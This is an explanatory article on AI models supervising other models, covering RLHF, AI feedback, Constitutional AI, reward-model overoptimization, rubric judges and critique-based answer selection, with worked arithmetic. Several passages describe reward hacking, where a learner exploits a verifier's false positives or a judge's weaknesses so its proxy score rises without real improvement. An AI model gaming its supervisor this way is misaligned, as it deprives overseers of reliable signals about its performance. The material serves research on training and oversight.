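# AI models that supervise other AI models, and what their feedback does to learning speed and accuracy

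## What does it mean for one model to supervise another?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. One such model supervises another when it evaluates what the other has written and that evaluation leads to a change in the other model, a different answer for the user, or a warning to somebody. The evaluating model is the *supervisor*. The model it evaluates is the *learner*, even if no one trains it afterward.

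Developers use models as supervisors largely because training can require so many judgments. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced a training method now in wide use, drew on about 144,000 math questions and sampled 64 answers to each. A single pass through those questions requires scoring more than nine million answers.

Suppose the learner is given an algebra problem and writes several solutions. The supervisor reads each one and returns a verdict, say 1 if it accepts the solution and 0 if it doesn't. A training algorithm then adjusts the learner's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make text like the accepted solutions slightly more probable and text like the rejected ones slightly less probable. The learner writes new solutions, the supervisor grades them, and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds or thousands of steps. With verdicts this simple, the supervisor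 only grades the learner's solutions and never supplies a correct one. Because its verdicts change the learner, they also affect which solutions it has to grade later.

### Forms and uses of feedback

A verdict can carry much more than a 1 or a 0.

| Form of the verdict | Example, for a flawed solution | Typical supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 0 | A *verifier*: a program or model that checks an answer against a key, or runs code against tests |
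| Preference | Solution A is better than solution B | A *judge*: a language model prompted or trained to compare or score outputs |
| Score | 0.31 | A *reward model*, trained on preference data to give each output a number |
| Score per step or token | Lines 1 and 2 high, line 3 low | A reward model for single steps, or a "teacher" model that rates every token |
| Critique | Line 3 drops the minus sign; restore it and solve again | A model that writes feedback in words |

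*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much they compress feedback. At one end, the learner trains on the full text of a critique, and at the other, on a judgment reduced to a single number. Compression removes the reason for the judgment, so a score of 0 doesn't show which line of the solution was wrong.

The same feedback can be used to revise an answer, train the model or choose among several answers. Tayal and colleagues give the example of a coding agent, a model that repairs software by writing changes and running them. The agent writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises. Its parameters don't change, so the benefit ends with that task. Later, its developers train the model on its successful and failed attempts, and the same test results then affect everything it does afterwards. A supervisor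 can also improve answers without any revision. In *best-of-n sampling*, the learner writes n answers and the supervisor keeps the one with the highest score.

A supervising model can also serve as a *monitor*, which watches another model's reasoning or actions and flags misbehaviour. A person or a separate program then decides what to do about it. The effect of a supervisor's error depends on how it is used. A bad choice among finished answers spoils one answer, whereas a bad verdict in training can permanently change the learner.

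### From verdict to changed model

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to update a model's parameters using a supervisor's verdicts. The model being trained is called a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. For a language model, each action is a token. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, and the *reward* is the number the supervisor gives it. A *policy update* is one small adjustment of the parameters to make high-reward rollouts more likely.

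Left to itself this procedure will move the learner to wherever the rewards are high, including places where they are high by mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives that as the reason why training on a reward model typically includes a penalty for drift. The algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where x is the task, y the answer, $\pi_\theta$ the learner and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes. The number β sets the price of drift. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

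$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. (Terminology is a mess here: *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls this quantity the reverse KL divergence and *Probe with Participation Trophies* calls it the forward one.)

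A toy case with only two possible answers shows how the penalty works. If the starting model gives them equal probability and training raises the first to 90%, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. If the starting model had given the first answer a probability of only 1%, raising it to 90% would produce a divergence of about 3.8, ten times as much. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the policy is penalized for increasing the probability of responses to which the starting model gave low probability. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, left the penalty out, in line with several reports on large training runs for mathematical reasoning.

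A raw reward is a poor guide to how hard to push, because a 1 on an easy problem means less than a 1 on a hard one. Algorithms therefore use an *advantage*, the reward relative to some baseline. The method from *DeepSeekMath*, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes its baseline from the other rollouts for the same task:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four rollouts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Some software divides by three instead of four when it computes the standard deviation, which gives 0.58 and advantages of about ±0.87, but the signs, which matter most here, stay the same. The update then makes the first and last rollouts more probable and the middle two less probable. In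 the basic version, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so the update pushes down a correct opening line in a failed solution as much as the line with the mistake.

If all four rollouts had succeeded, or all four had failed, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. Only the KL penalty would then change the model, even though the rollouts had already used computer time. To avoid such updates, *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) kept a buffer of rollouts with nonzero advantages and updated the model only when the buffer was full.

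Training one network on another's evaluations is much older than chatbots. In actor-critic methods, which go back to the early 1980s, an actor chooses actions, a critic learns to predict future reward, and the actor learns from the difference between the prediction and the result. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) still uses a critic, often as large as the learner, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). GRPO, which descends from PPO, drops the critic and so saves memory. Generative adversarial networks, which date from 2014, pair a network that produces images with one that learns to tell them from real photographs. In distillation, which became popular in the following years, a small network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became widely known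 in 2017, when OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between pairs of video clips. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. In the third step, the reward model supervises the language model, and humans contribute only through the data collected earlier.

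### Proxy reward and true reward

Lambert describes the reward signal in RLHF as "at best a proxy objective". The *proxy reward* is the score that the supervisor gives, and the *true reward* is the score that a correct evaluator would give. A supervisor that accepts or rejects outputs can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a bad output that it accepts, and a *false negative* is a good output that it rejects. The terms are reversed for monitors, where "positive" means flagged, so a false positive is a false alarm and a false negative is a miss.

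Different supervisors err in different directions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based answer checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model in the same role produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. If those figures are the shares of correct answers rejected and wrong answers accepted, a learner that is right half the time would score about 45% under the rule-based checker and about 59% under the language model. Because the same learner can get such different scores, accuracy has to mean performance under a trusted evaluator, never under the supervisor itself.

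In training, the supervisor's errors also distort the advantages. Suppose it wrongly accepts the second of the four rollouts above, so that the rewards become 1, 1, 0, 1. Each accepted rollout then has an advantage of about +0.58, and the rejected one has −1.73. The wrong solution is reinforced as strongly as the two correct ones, which are reinforced less than before. If the supervisor instead wrongly rejects the fourth rollout, the first gets +1.73 and the fourth, a correct solution, gets −0.58. As Gupta and Joshi observe, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. When errors are random, they scale the learning signal roughly by Youden's J, the rate at which the verifier accepts correct outputs minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In experiments on code generation, though, false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same J. When the learner can learn to produce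 false positives, the result is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises but performance on the task does not improve.

Anyone who plots only the proxy reward will miss this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built a setting in which both rewards are visible. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of human graders and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. On those labels they trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, optimised learners against the proxies, and recorded both scores against the distance from the starting model. The proxy score went on climbing. The gold score climbed, peaked and fell. For best-of-n sampling the gold score followed

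$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \quad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where this β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the price of drift. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting value at d = α/β, beyond which all the optimisation has made the answers worse than no optimisation at all. Nothing on the proxy curve marks either point.

In these experiments, the KL penalty acted much like stopping early. It did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to their settings. How far a model can usefully drift seems to depend on how much data its supervisor was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model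 and K is the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further drift adds no achievable gain and risks fitting the reward model's mistakes. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law fitted closely (R² of 97% to 99%). Improving supervision this way takes a lot of data, since going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 11%.

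The gold model in both studies is correct by definition. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to decide what the true reward is, and this is not always obvious, even for a mathematics problem. If the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through a faulty argument is a false positive. Usable substitutes for the true reward include audited answer keys, tests not used in training, and human graders. Gupta and Joshi recommend that every study report such an independent reward alongside the training reward.

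### Speed and accuracy

Learning speed is how many training steps, rollouts or labels, or how much computing time, a model needs to reach a given accuracy. These measures can disagree. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier that tries rules first and then consults a model added 2.3 points of accuracy, but training took 25.7% longer. Counting only training steps would show the gain in accuracy but not the extra time.

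Accuracy also needs a definition. It may mean the share of single attempts that succeed, the share of problems on which a majority vote over many attempts is right, or the share on which at least one attempt is right. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning raised its model's majority-vote accuracy but not the share of problems on which at least one attempt was right.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, remarks that researchers frequently conflate faster learning with a higher end point. Khatri and colleagues separate them by fitting a curve to each training run:

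$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

C is the computing time used, R₀ is the starting reward, and A is the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the computing time at which half the gain has been achieved, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve was fitted to the average pass rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, with 16 answers sampled for each problem after every 100 training steps. A change that cut the machines' idle time mostly raised B, so the learner reached nearly the same ceiling sooner. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. That second change did not involve the supervisor, so a low ceiling is not by itself evidence of bad supervision. The pass rate also depends on an answer checker, and if the checker were faulty, A would be the ceiling of the proxy reward rather than of true accuracy.

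Curves of this kind can cross. Suppose two runs both start at 0.3 with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.5 and reaches its midpoint at 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.7 and reaches its midpoint at 4,000. The first leads by 0.40 to 0.38 after 1,000 hours, the two are level at 2,000, and the second leads by 0.57 to 0.48 at 8,000. An experimenter who stopped at 1,000 hours would pick the first run, even though the second ends up higher.

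Most experimenters stop early. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau typically appears only late in training, far beyond the reach of most runs with limited computing budgets, and that a logarithmic curve with no ceiling also fits the observed range very well. So when a short run with a faulty supervisor lags behind one with a reliable supervisor, more training may close the gap, or the gap may be the first sign of a lower ceiling. The data from that run alone will often fit both explanations.

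## Can AI judgments replace human ones in training?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same steps as RLHF, except that a language model, rather than people, compares the answers. The case for RLAIF looks strong compared with using human labels, but much weaker compared with having the same language model write the answers itself.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) made the first serious attempt to replace human judgments with AI ones in *Constitutional AI*. They worked at the AI company Anthropic and wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests without using human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles in plain English, which they called a constitution. They started with a model that had been trained with human feedback only to be helpful, so it would help with nearly anything.

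Training starts with prompts designed to draw harmful replies from this model. In one example, the user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to criticise its reply, and it writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Next, they ask it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the new version advises against getting into the wifi. Each round of criticism and revision uses a principle drawn at random. With four rounds for each of 182,831 prompts, this produces about 731,000 revised replies.

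The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful. Revising without a critique made no noticeable difference for large models but gave worse results for small ones.

Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a fresh model to reproduce the revisions, mixing in ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful. They fine-tuned it partly to shorten the reinforcement learning that follows, because a model that already gives mostly harmless replies has less to discover by trial and error.

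The fine-tuned model then writes two replies to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model receives the conversation, one principle and the two replies as options (A) and (B). The researchers read off the probability that the feedback model gives to each letter. If it puts 70% on (A) and 30% on (B), the label for that pair is 0.7. A reward model learns from these labels through the usual formula for preferences,

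$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

where r₁ and r₂ are its scores for the two replies and ≻ means "is better than". A label of 0.7 pulls the scores towards a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Graded labels like this worked much better than plain zeros and ones. But when the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its labels tended to be close to 0 or 1, and a label of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 4.6. Learners trained on such labels gave more extreme replies. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, which limits the gap to about 0.41.

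The last step is reinforcement learning against the reward model, as in RLHF. The reward model's training data also included 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so the AI labels replaced only the human judgments of harm.

Crowdworkers then compared the finished models in conversation. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the model trained with AI labels less harmful than one trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers note, however, that the crowdworkers who supplied the older harm labels had tended to reward evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", whereas those who judged the finished models were told to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one. The model with human labels was therefore tested against a different standard from the one it had learned.

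So part of the advantage probably comes from the newer instructions. That is still a practical benefit of the method, because rewriting a principle takes minutes, far less time than collecting new labels. When over-trained models became harsh with users or padded their replies with stock reassurance, the researchers reworded some principles, and the behaviour seemed to improve. But the experiment doesn't show that a model judges harm better than people do.

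### AI labels against human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner comparison at Google, changing little between runs except the source of the labels. The labeller was PaLM 2 L, a large general-purpose model, and the learner was a much smaller model of the same family. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, being helpful in conversation and being harmless in conversation. Because such models favour a position, the researchers showed PaLM 2 L each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and averaged the results. The large model picked the same position after the swap 18% of the time, and the smallest one did so 56% of the time.

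Human raters, three to each item, then ranked answers from the finished models. The figures in brackets are estimates for answers of equal length.

| Share of comparisons won | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against the starting model | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human feedback against the starting model | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

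For harmlessness, the raters marked each reply separately. They judged 88% of replies harmless from the model trained with AI feedback, 76% from the model trained with human feedback, and 64% from the starting model.

The models trained on AI and human feedback both wrote summaries averaging more than 160 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model, and raters tend to prefer longer summaries. Correcting for length cuts the apparent improvement by more than half, from 21 points above an even split to 9. After the correction, AI and human feedback still perform about equally well.

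With its best prompt, PaLM 2 L agreed with the human choice on 78% of summary pairs, close to the 73–77% rate at which human annotators agree with one another. The 78% may be too high, because it comes from pairs on which the annotators were confident. Reward models trained on the AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3% for summaries, and 67.8% against 76.0% for helpfulness). Even so, the models trained with AI feedback performed about as well as those trained with human feedback. For summaries, combining both kinds of label brought no improvement over human labels alone.

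Lee and colleagues estimate that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure assumes that the model reads an 830-token prompt twice and writes a 61-token explanation each time, at GPT-4's 2023 prices, although PaLM 2 did the labelling. The human figure assumes 304 words at about $0.11 per 50 words. At these rates, labelling the 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with humans. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI labeller, and its prices are three years old, so it is useful only as a rough tenfold ratio.

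The win rates describe finished models, so they measure accuracy, not learning speed. The clear time saving is in collecting labels, which happens before training begins.

A further experiment dropped the reward model altogether. A reward model trained on the starting model's answers can go stale, because the learner's answers drift away from anything in its training data. In direct RLAIF, the labeller itself scores each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average score weighted by probability,

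$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the labeller puts 20% on a score of 6, 50% on 7 and 30% on 8, then s is 7.1. With a labeller as small as the learner, raters preferred the direct version's summaries to those of the reward-model version 60% of the time, or 56% after the length correction. The price is that the labeller has to read every rollout. With a reward model in between, the labeller's work ends before reinforcement learning begins, which is why a developer can afford a much larger one there.

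### Feedback or answers from the same model

A model that can tell which of two answers is better can usually also write an answer. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared these two uses of a strong model in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. Popular recipes at the time first fine-tuned a learner on answers from a teacher model, GPT-3.5, and then trained it on preferences from a stronger critic model, GPT-4. An improvement in the second stage might therefore come from the feedback or from the switch to a stronger model.

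The researchers fine-tuned each learner on answers to 10% of a fixed set of instructions and used the other 90% for feedback with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They measured success on AlpacaEval, in which an evaluator model compares a learner's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model.

With the popular recipe, training on GPT-4's preferences raised the win rate by more than 10 points for most learners, and by 14.4 points for Mistral 7B. The researchers then skipped the feedback and fine-tuned learners on GPT-4's own answers to all the instructions. For every base model, this matched or beat training with feedback. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

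When GPT-4 was both the teacher that wrote the fine-tuning answers and the critic that gave the preferences, the feedback stage added little or nothing over fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone. In this setting, nearly all the gain from feedback had therefore come from the difference in strength between teacher and critic.

A small simulation in the same paper suggests a reason. It has 100 possible actions, a teacher whose choices cluster around the 80th percentile of quality, and a student whose choices cluster around the 40th. A perfect critic can tell the student which of its own samples are better, but almost none of them are good, so the student improves but still ends up worse than a copy of the teacher. In the real experiments, one answer in each pair came from the teacher, so a lack of good examples can't fully explain those results. The base model also mattered. Llama 7B reached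 45.0% with preferences between its own answers and 47.6% with preferences between Mistral's, while Mistral reached 71.1% with its own and 68.5% with Llama's.

Sharma and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Lee's group, which compared AI labels with human labels but didn't train a learner on summaries written by PaLM 2 L. The trade-off is also different for human supervisors, who find it easier to compare two essays than to write a good one. A language model may use more computation to compare two essays than to write one, because it has to read both.

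Copying the stronger model does not always work best, either. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning it on answers from a model ten times its size lowered its average on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise constraints, from 77.3 to 69.8. Imitation seems to help most when the learner is still far behind its teacher in the skill being taught, and Sharma's base models had not yet learned to follow instructions at all.

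### Reasoning judges and rubrics

According to Lambert, models became dependable judges only with the GPT-4 generation. Since then, he writes, model-written answers have largely replaced human ones in fine-tuning data, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. He adds that academic studies find AI preference labels about as good as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Models have thus replaced people most thoroughly as writers of answers, as Sharma's results would suggest.

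Developers have also had judges reason before giving a verdict. In Lee's version, the labeller first explains which summary is better, and the researchers then feed the explanation back to it and read the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2". With a basic prompt, this raised agreement with people from 76.1% to 77.5% for summaries and from 67.8% to 69.1% for helpfulness. Averaging over 16 randomly sampled explanations lowered agreement from 78.0% to as little as 72.8%, whereas Bai's group had found a small benefit from averaging over five. Lee's PaLM 2 labellers had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so these modest gains are a poor guide to judges since trained to reason.

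The other change is to give the judge a list of criteria for each task, known as a rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter learner on medical and scientific questions, where no program can check a free-form answer. In the explicit version, a judge marks each criterion as met (1) or unmet (0), and the reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

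where c_j is the mark and w_j the weight. The weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall, which the rubric words so that avoiding it earns the mark. With a single criterion of weight 1, the formula reduces to an ordinary accept-or-reject verifier.

Real rubrics have 7 to 20 items. This example shows the arithmetic with an invented four-item rubric for a user who reports sudden chest pain spreading to the left arm.

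| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 1.0 (essential) | 1 | 0 |
| Names a heart attack as a possible cause | 0.7 (important) | 1 | 1 |
| Lists what to have ready for the crew | 0.3 (optional) | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids suggesting that the user drive to hospital | 0.9 (pitfall) | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 2.6/2.9 = 0.90 | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 |

Reply B leaves out the most important point and still gets two thirds of the marks. Gunjal and colleagues call such fixed sums brittle. They got their best results from an implicit version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10.

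Compared with a judge that scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, the implicit version did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics that physicians wrote, and up to 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Those are relative gains. A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training prompts from HealthBench itself, gives absolute scores and shows where they come from:

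| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10, no help for the judge | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by humans | 34.8% |
| AI rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

AI-written rubrics did as well as human ones when the model writing them had a good reference answer to work from. That answer seems to account for a large part of the gain. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses the judge with a reference answer, but the difference in these figures is 0.3 points. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites one study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open-ended ones outperformed using either alone.

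Viswanathan and colleagues built something similar for everyday instructions. A large model writes a checklist by looking at several answers of varying quality and listing the ways they could fail. A 72-billion-parameter judge then scores an answer on each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers average 25 of these scores. Where a program can check an item exactly ("contains three commas"), its result counts for half of the item's score. The researchers then use DPO to train the learner on the 40% of answer pairs that differ most on at least one item.

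The most informative comparison uses the same judge with and without the checklist. Without the checklist, training lowered the learner's IFEval average from 77.3 to 75.2 and its score on InFoBench, another test of instruction-following, from 78.1 to 76.1. With it, the scores rose to 78.6 and 84.1.

The checklist also beat specialised reward models on most of the tests. One of these models, Skywork, ranked fourth on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model picks the answer people prefer. Training on Skywork's scores helped on InFoBench and clearly beat the checklist on AlpacaEval, but it cut the strictest IFEval measure from 72.5 to 68.0, while training with the checklist left it at 72.6. A high benchmark rank evidently doesn't guarantee that a reward model will be good for training. Lee and colleagues compared two reward models for summaries, which predicted human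 choices 77.9% and 74.2% of the time, and found that raters preferred the learner trained on the less accurate one 59% of the time. A benchmark averages over a fixed set of answers, but a learner needs a supervisor that correctly judges the differences among the learner's own answers. Learners can also exploit weaknesses in rubric and reasoning judges, which a test on fixed answers won't reveal.

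### When the evaluator is also an AI

Lee's finding that AI feedback "matches" human feedback means that human raters showed no significant preference between the finished models trained on each. The AI and human labels agreed on only about four in five pairs at best, and the models may still have behaved differently.

If an AI evaluator replaces the raters, a tie means less. Suppose that people would prefer model 1 to model 2 in a share p of cases, and that the evaluator agrees with people at rate a, with its errors falling at random. The evaluator will then report a win rate of

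$$w = ap + (1-a)(1-p)$$

If people prefer one model's outputs 60% of the time, and an evaluator agrees with them 78% of the time and disagrees at random, the evaluator will favor that model about 56% of the time. Random disagreement pulls every result towards an even split, so a noisy evaluator can hide a real difference between human and AI feedback.

Errors that the evaluator shares with the training judge have the opposite effect, making feedback look more effective than it is. If both overvalue length, the learner will write longer answers, and the evaluator will count that as progress. Sharma's group deliberately used one model, with one prompt, as both critic and evaluator. That should have favoured feedback, yet feedback did no better than fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers. But a judge may also favour text from models like itself, which would have helped the fine-tuned learners when GPT-4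 compared them. Without human raters, it's hard to say how far these two effects cancel.

The same caution applies to the rubric results. The model that gave the rewards in training, gpt-4o-mini, also graded the HealthBench answers, although it used criteria written by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, the relative gain was at most 7%, compared with 31% on HealthBench. Using the same model for training and grading may not explain this gap, because the two tests also cover different subjects. Gunjal and colleagues also checked their judges against human preferences, using pairs of answers in which a practitioner had approved one and the other was a deliberately altered version. Rubrics helped judges of every size pick the approved answer, and helped small judges most. However, flaws that researchers introduce by editing are easier to anticipate than those a model develops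 while training against the judge.

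## How much does a critic improve another model's answers?

A supervisor can improve finished answers by critiquing them for the learner to revise, or by choosing among several answers. The benefit depends mainly on how often the supervisor catches wrong answers and how often it marks right ones as wrong.

### The arithmetic of revision

Suppose a learner gets 60 out of 100 answers right. A critic flags 80% of the wrong answers (32) and 10% of the right ones (6), and the learner revises every flagged answer. Revision corrects half of the flagged wrong answers (16) and spoils 30% of the flagged right ones (1.8 on average). Accuracy rises from 60% to 74.2% (60 + 16 − 1.8).

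In symbols, accuracy after revision is

$$a' = a - a f s + (1-a)\,d h$$

where a is the accuracy before revision, f the share of right answers flagged, s the share of those that revision spoils, d the share of wrong answers flagged, and h the share of those that revision repairs. False alarms cancel the whole gain once f reaches (1−a)dh/(as). For this learner that takes a false-alarm rate of 89%, so even a rather careless critic helps. A better learner has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair, and the margin shrinks quickly.

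| Accuracy before revision | After, with 10% false alarms | After, with 40% false alarms | False-alarm rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 89% |
| 80% | 85.6% | 78.4% | 33% |
| 90% | 91.3% | 83.2% | 15% |
| 95% | 94.2% | 85.6% | 7% |

The critic that adds 14 points to the weakest learner makes the strongest one slightly worse.

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes repeated revision using the probability that a right answer stays right and the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. In the example, these are 0.97 and 0.4. If they stayed constant across rounds, accuracy would settle at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.03), or 93%, regardless of the starting accuracy. With 40% false alarms, it would settle at 77%.

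### Choosing among several answers

The same critic can act as a filter. The learner writes an answer, and if the critic flags it, the learner discards it and writes a new one from scratch. This is called rejection sampling. The share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{a\cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{a\cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-a)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR, the true and false positive rates, are the shares of right and wrong answers that the critic accepts. Here they are 90% and 20%, which gives 0.54/(0.54 + 0.08), or 87.1%. The learner needs about 1.6 attempts per question on average.

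That looks much better than the 74.2% from revision, but the formula applies to one question at a time. An average of 60% could mean 90% on half the questions and 30% on the other half. Filtering would raise these to 97.6% and 65.9%, an average of 81.7%. If the learner always solved 60% of the questions and always failed the rest, filtering would gain nothing, because the failed questions would have no right answers to pick from. A critique can still help on those questions if it gives the learner new information.

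Best-of-n sampling shows why extra samples stop helping. If the critic only accepts or rejects, and the system picks at random among the accepted answers (or among all of them when the critic rejects every one), this is the result for a question that the learner gets right 60% of the time:

| Answers sampled | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer is right | 60.0% | 76.8% | 85.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

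With eight samples, the critic almost always accepts at least one answer. More samples only add to the accepted answers, about one in eight of which is wrong, and the critic can't distinguish those from the correct ones.

A supervisor that gives graded scores can do better, because it can demand a higher score. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out how much better. Their analysis uses the ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the passing score changes. As selection becomes stricter, accuracy approaches

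$$\frac{T'(0)\,a}{T'(0)\,a + (1-a)}$$

where T′(0) is the slope of the curve at its strict end, roughly the ratio of TPR to FPR when only the very highest scores pass. If that slope is 10, accuracy can reach 93.8% on a question that the learner gets right 60% of the time, but only 52.6% on one that it gets right 10% of the time. The limit is 100% only if some passing score admits right answers and no wrong ones. Otherwise a few wrong answers score as high as the best right ones, and a larger sample turns up more of both.

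Rejection sampling and best-of-n approach the same limit, but rejection sampling needs fewer samples if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that lower-scoring answers are less likely to be correct. If the curve isn't concave, the top-scoring answers may be wrong more often than lower-scoring ones, and best-of-n can get worse as n grows, much as it did in Gao's experiments with reward models.

Dorner and colleagues checked these predictions by sampling 1,000 answers to each of a few questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and found a close match. They then used Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, to answer the whole test set, with models of 4 and 32 billion parameters as verifiers. The two verifiers gave the same accuracy at small sample sizes but clearly different accuracy at larger ones. A trial with a few samples therefore doesn't show which verifier to choose for a system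 that will draw many.

If reinforcement learning uses an accept-or-reject verifier as its reward, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model goes to zero, the best possible policy produces the same mix of answers as rejection sampling. The ceiling on rejection sampling may therefore apply to training too.

### Better selectors

Raising the limit on how much a critic can improve answers requires a better verifier, and one way to build one is to have it write a critique before it gives a score. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta built such a verifier, Critic-RM, from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct without using a stronger model. The model writes ten critiques of each answer in a set of preference pairs, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers discard any pair in which the preferred answer doesn't get the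 higher average score. They then have the model either rank the remaining critiques or merge them into summaries, and they train it first to write such critiques and then to score answers using a critique.

On RewardBench, an ordinary reward model trained on the same preference data picked the better answer 86.4% of the time. Critic-RM did so 89.6% of the time with merged critiques and 90.5% with ranked ones. Most of the improvement came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to about 94%, while accuracy on ordinary chat didn't improve. A competing method that also writes critiques, but doesn't filter them as Critic-RM does, reached 87.6%. Critic-RM needed only a tenth of the labelled data to beat the ordinary reward model, which is a gain in learning speed for the supervisor. Its disadvantage is that it has to write a critique every time it scores an answer.

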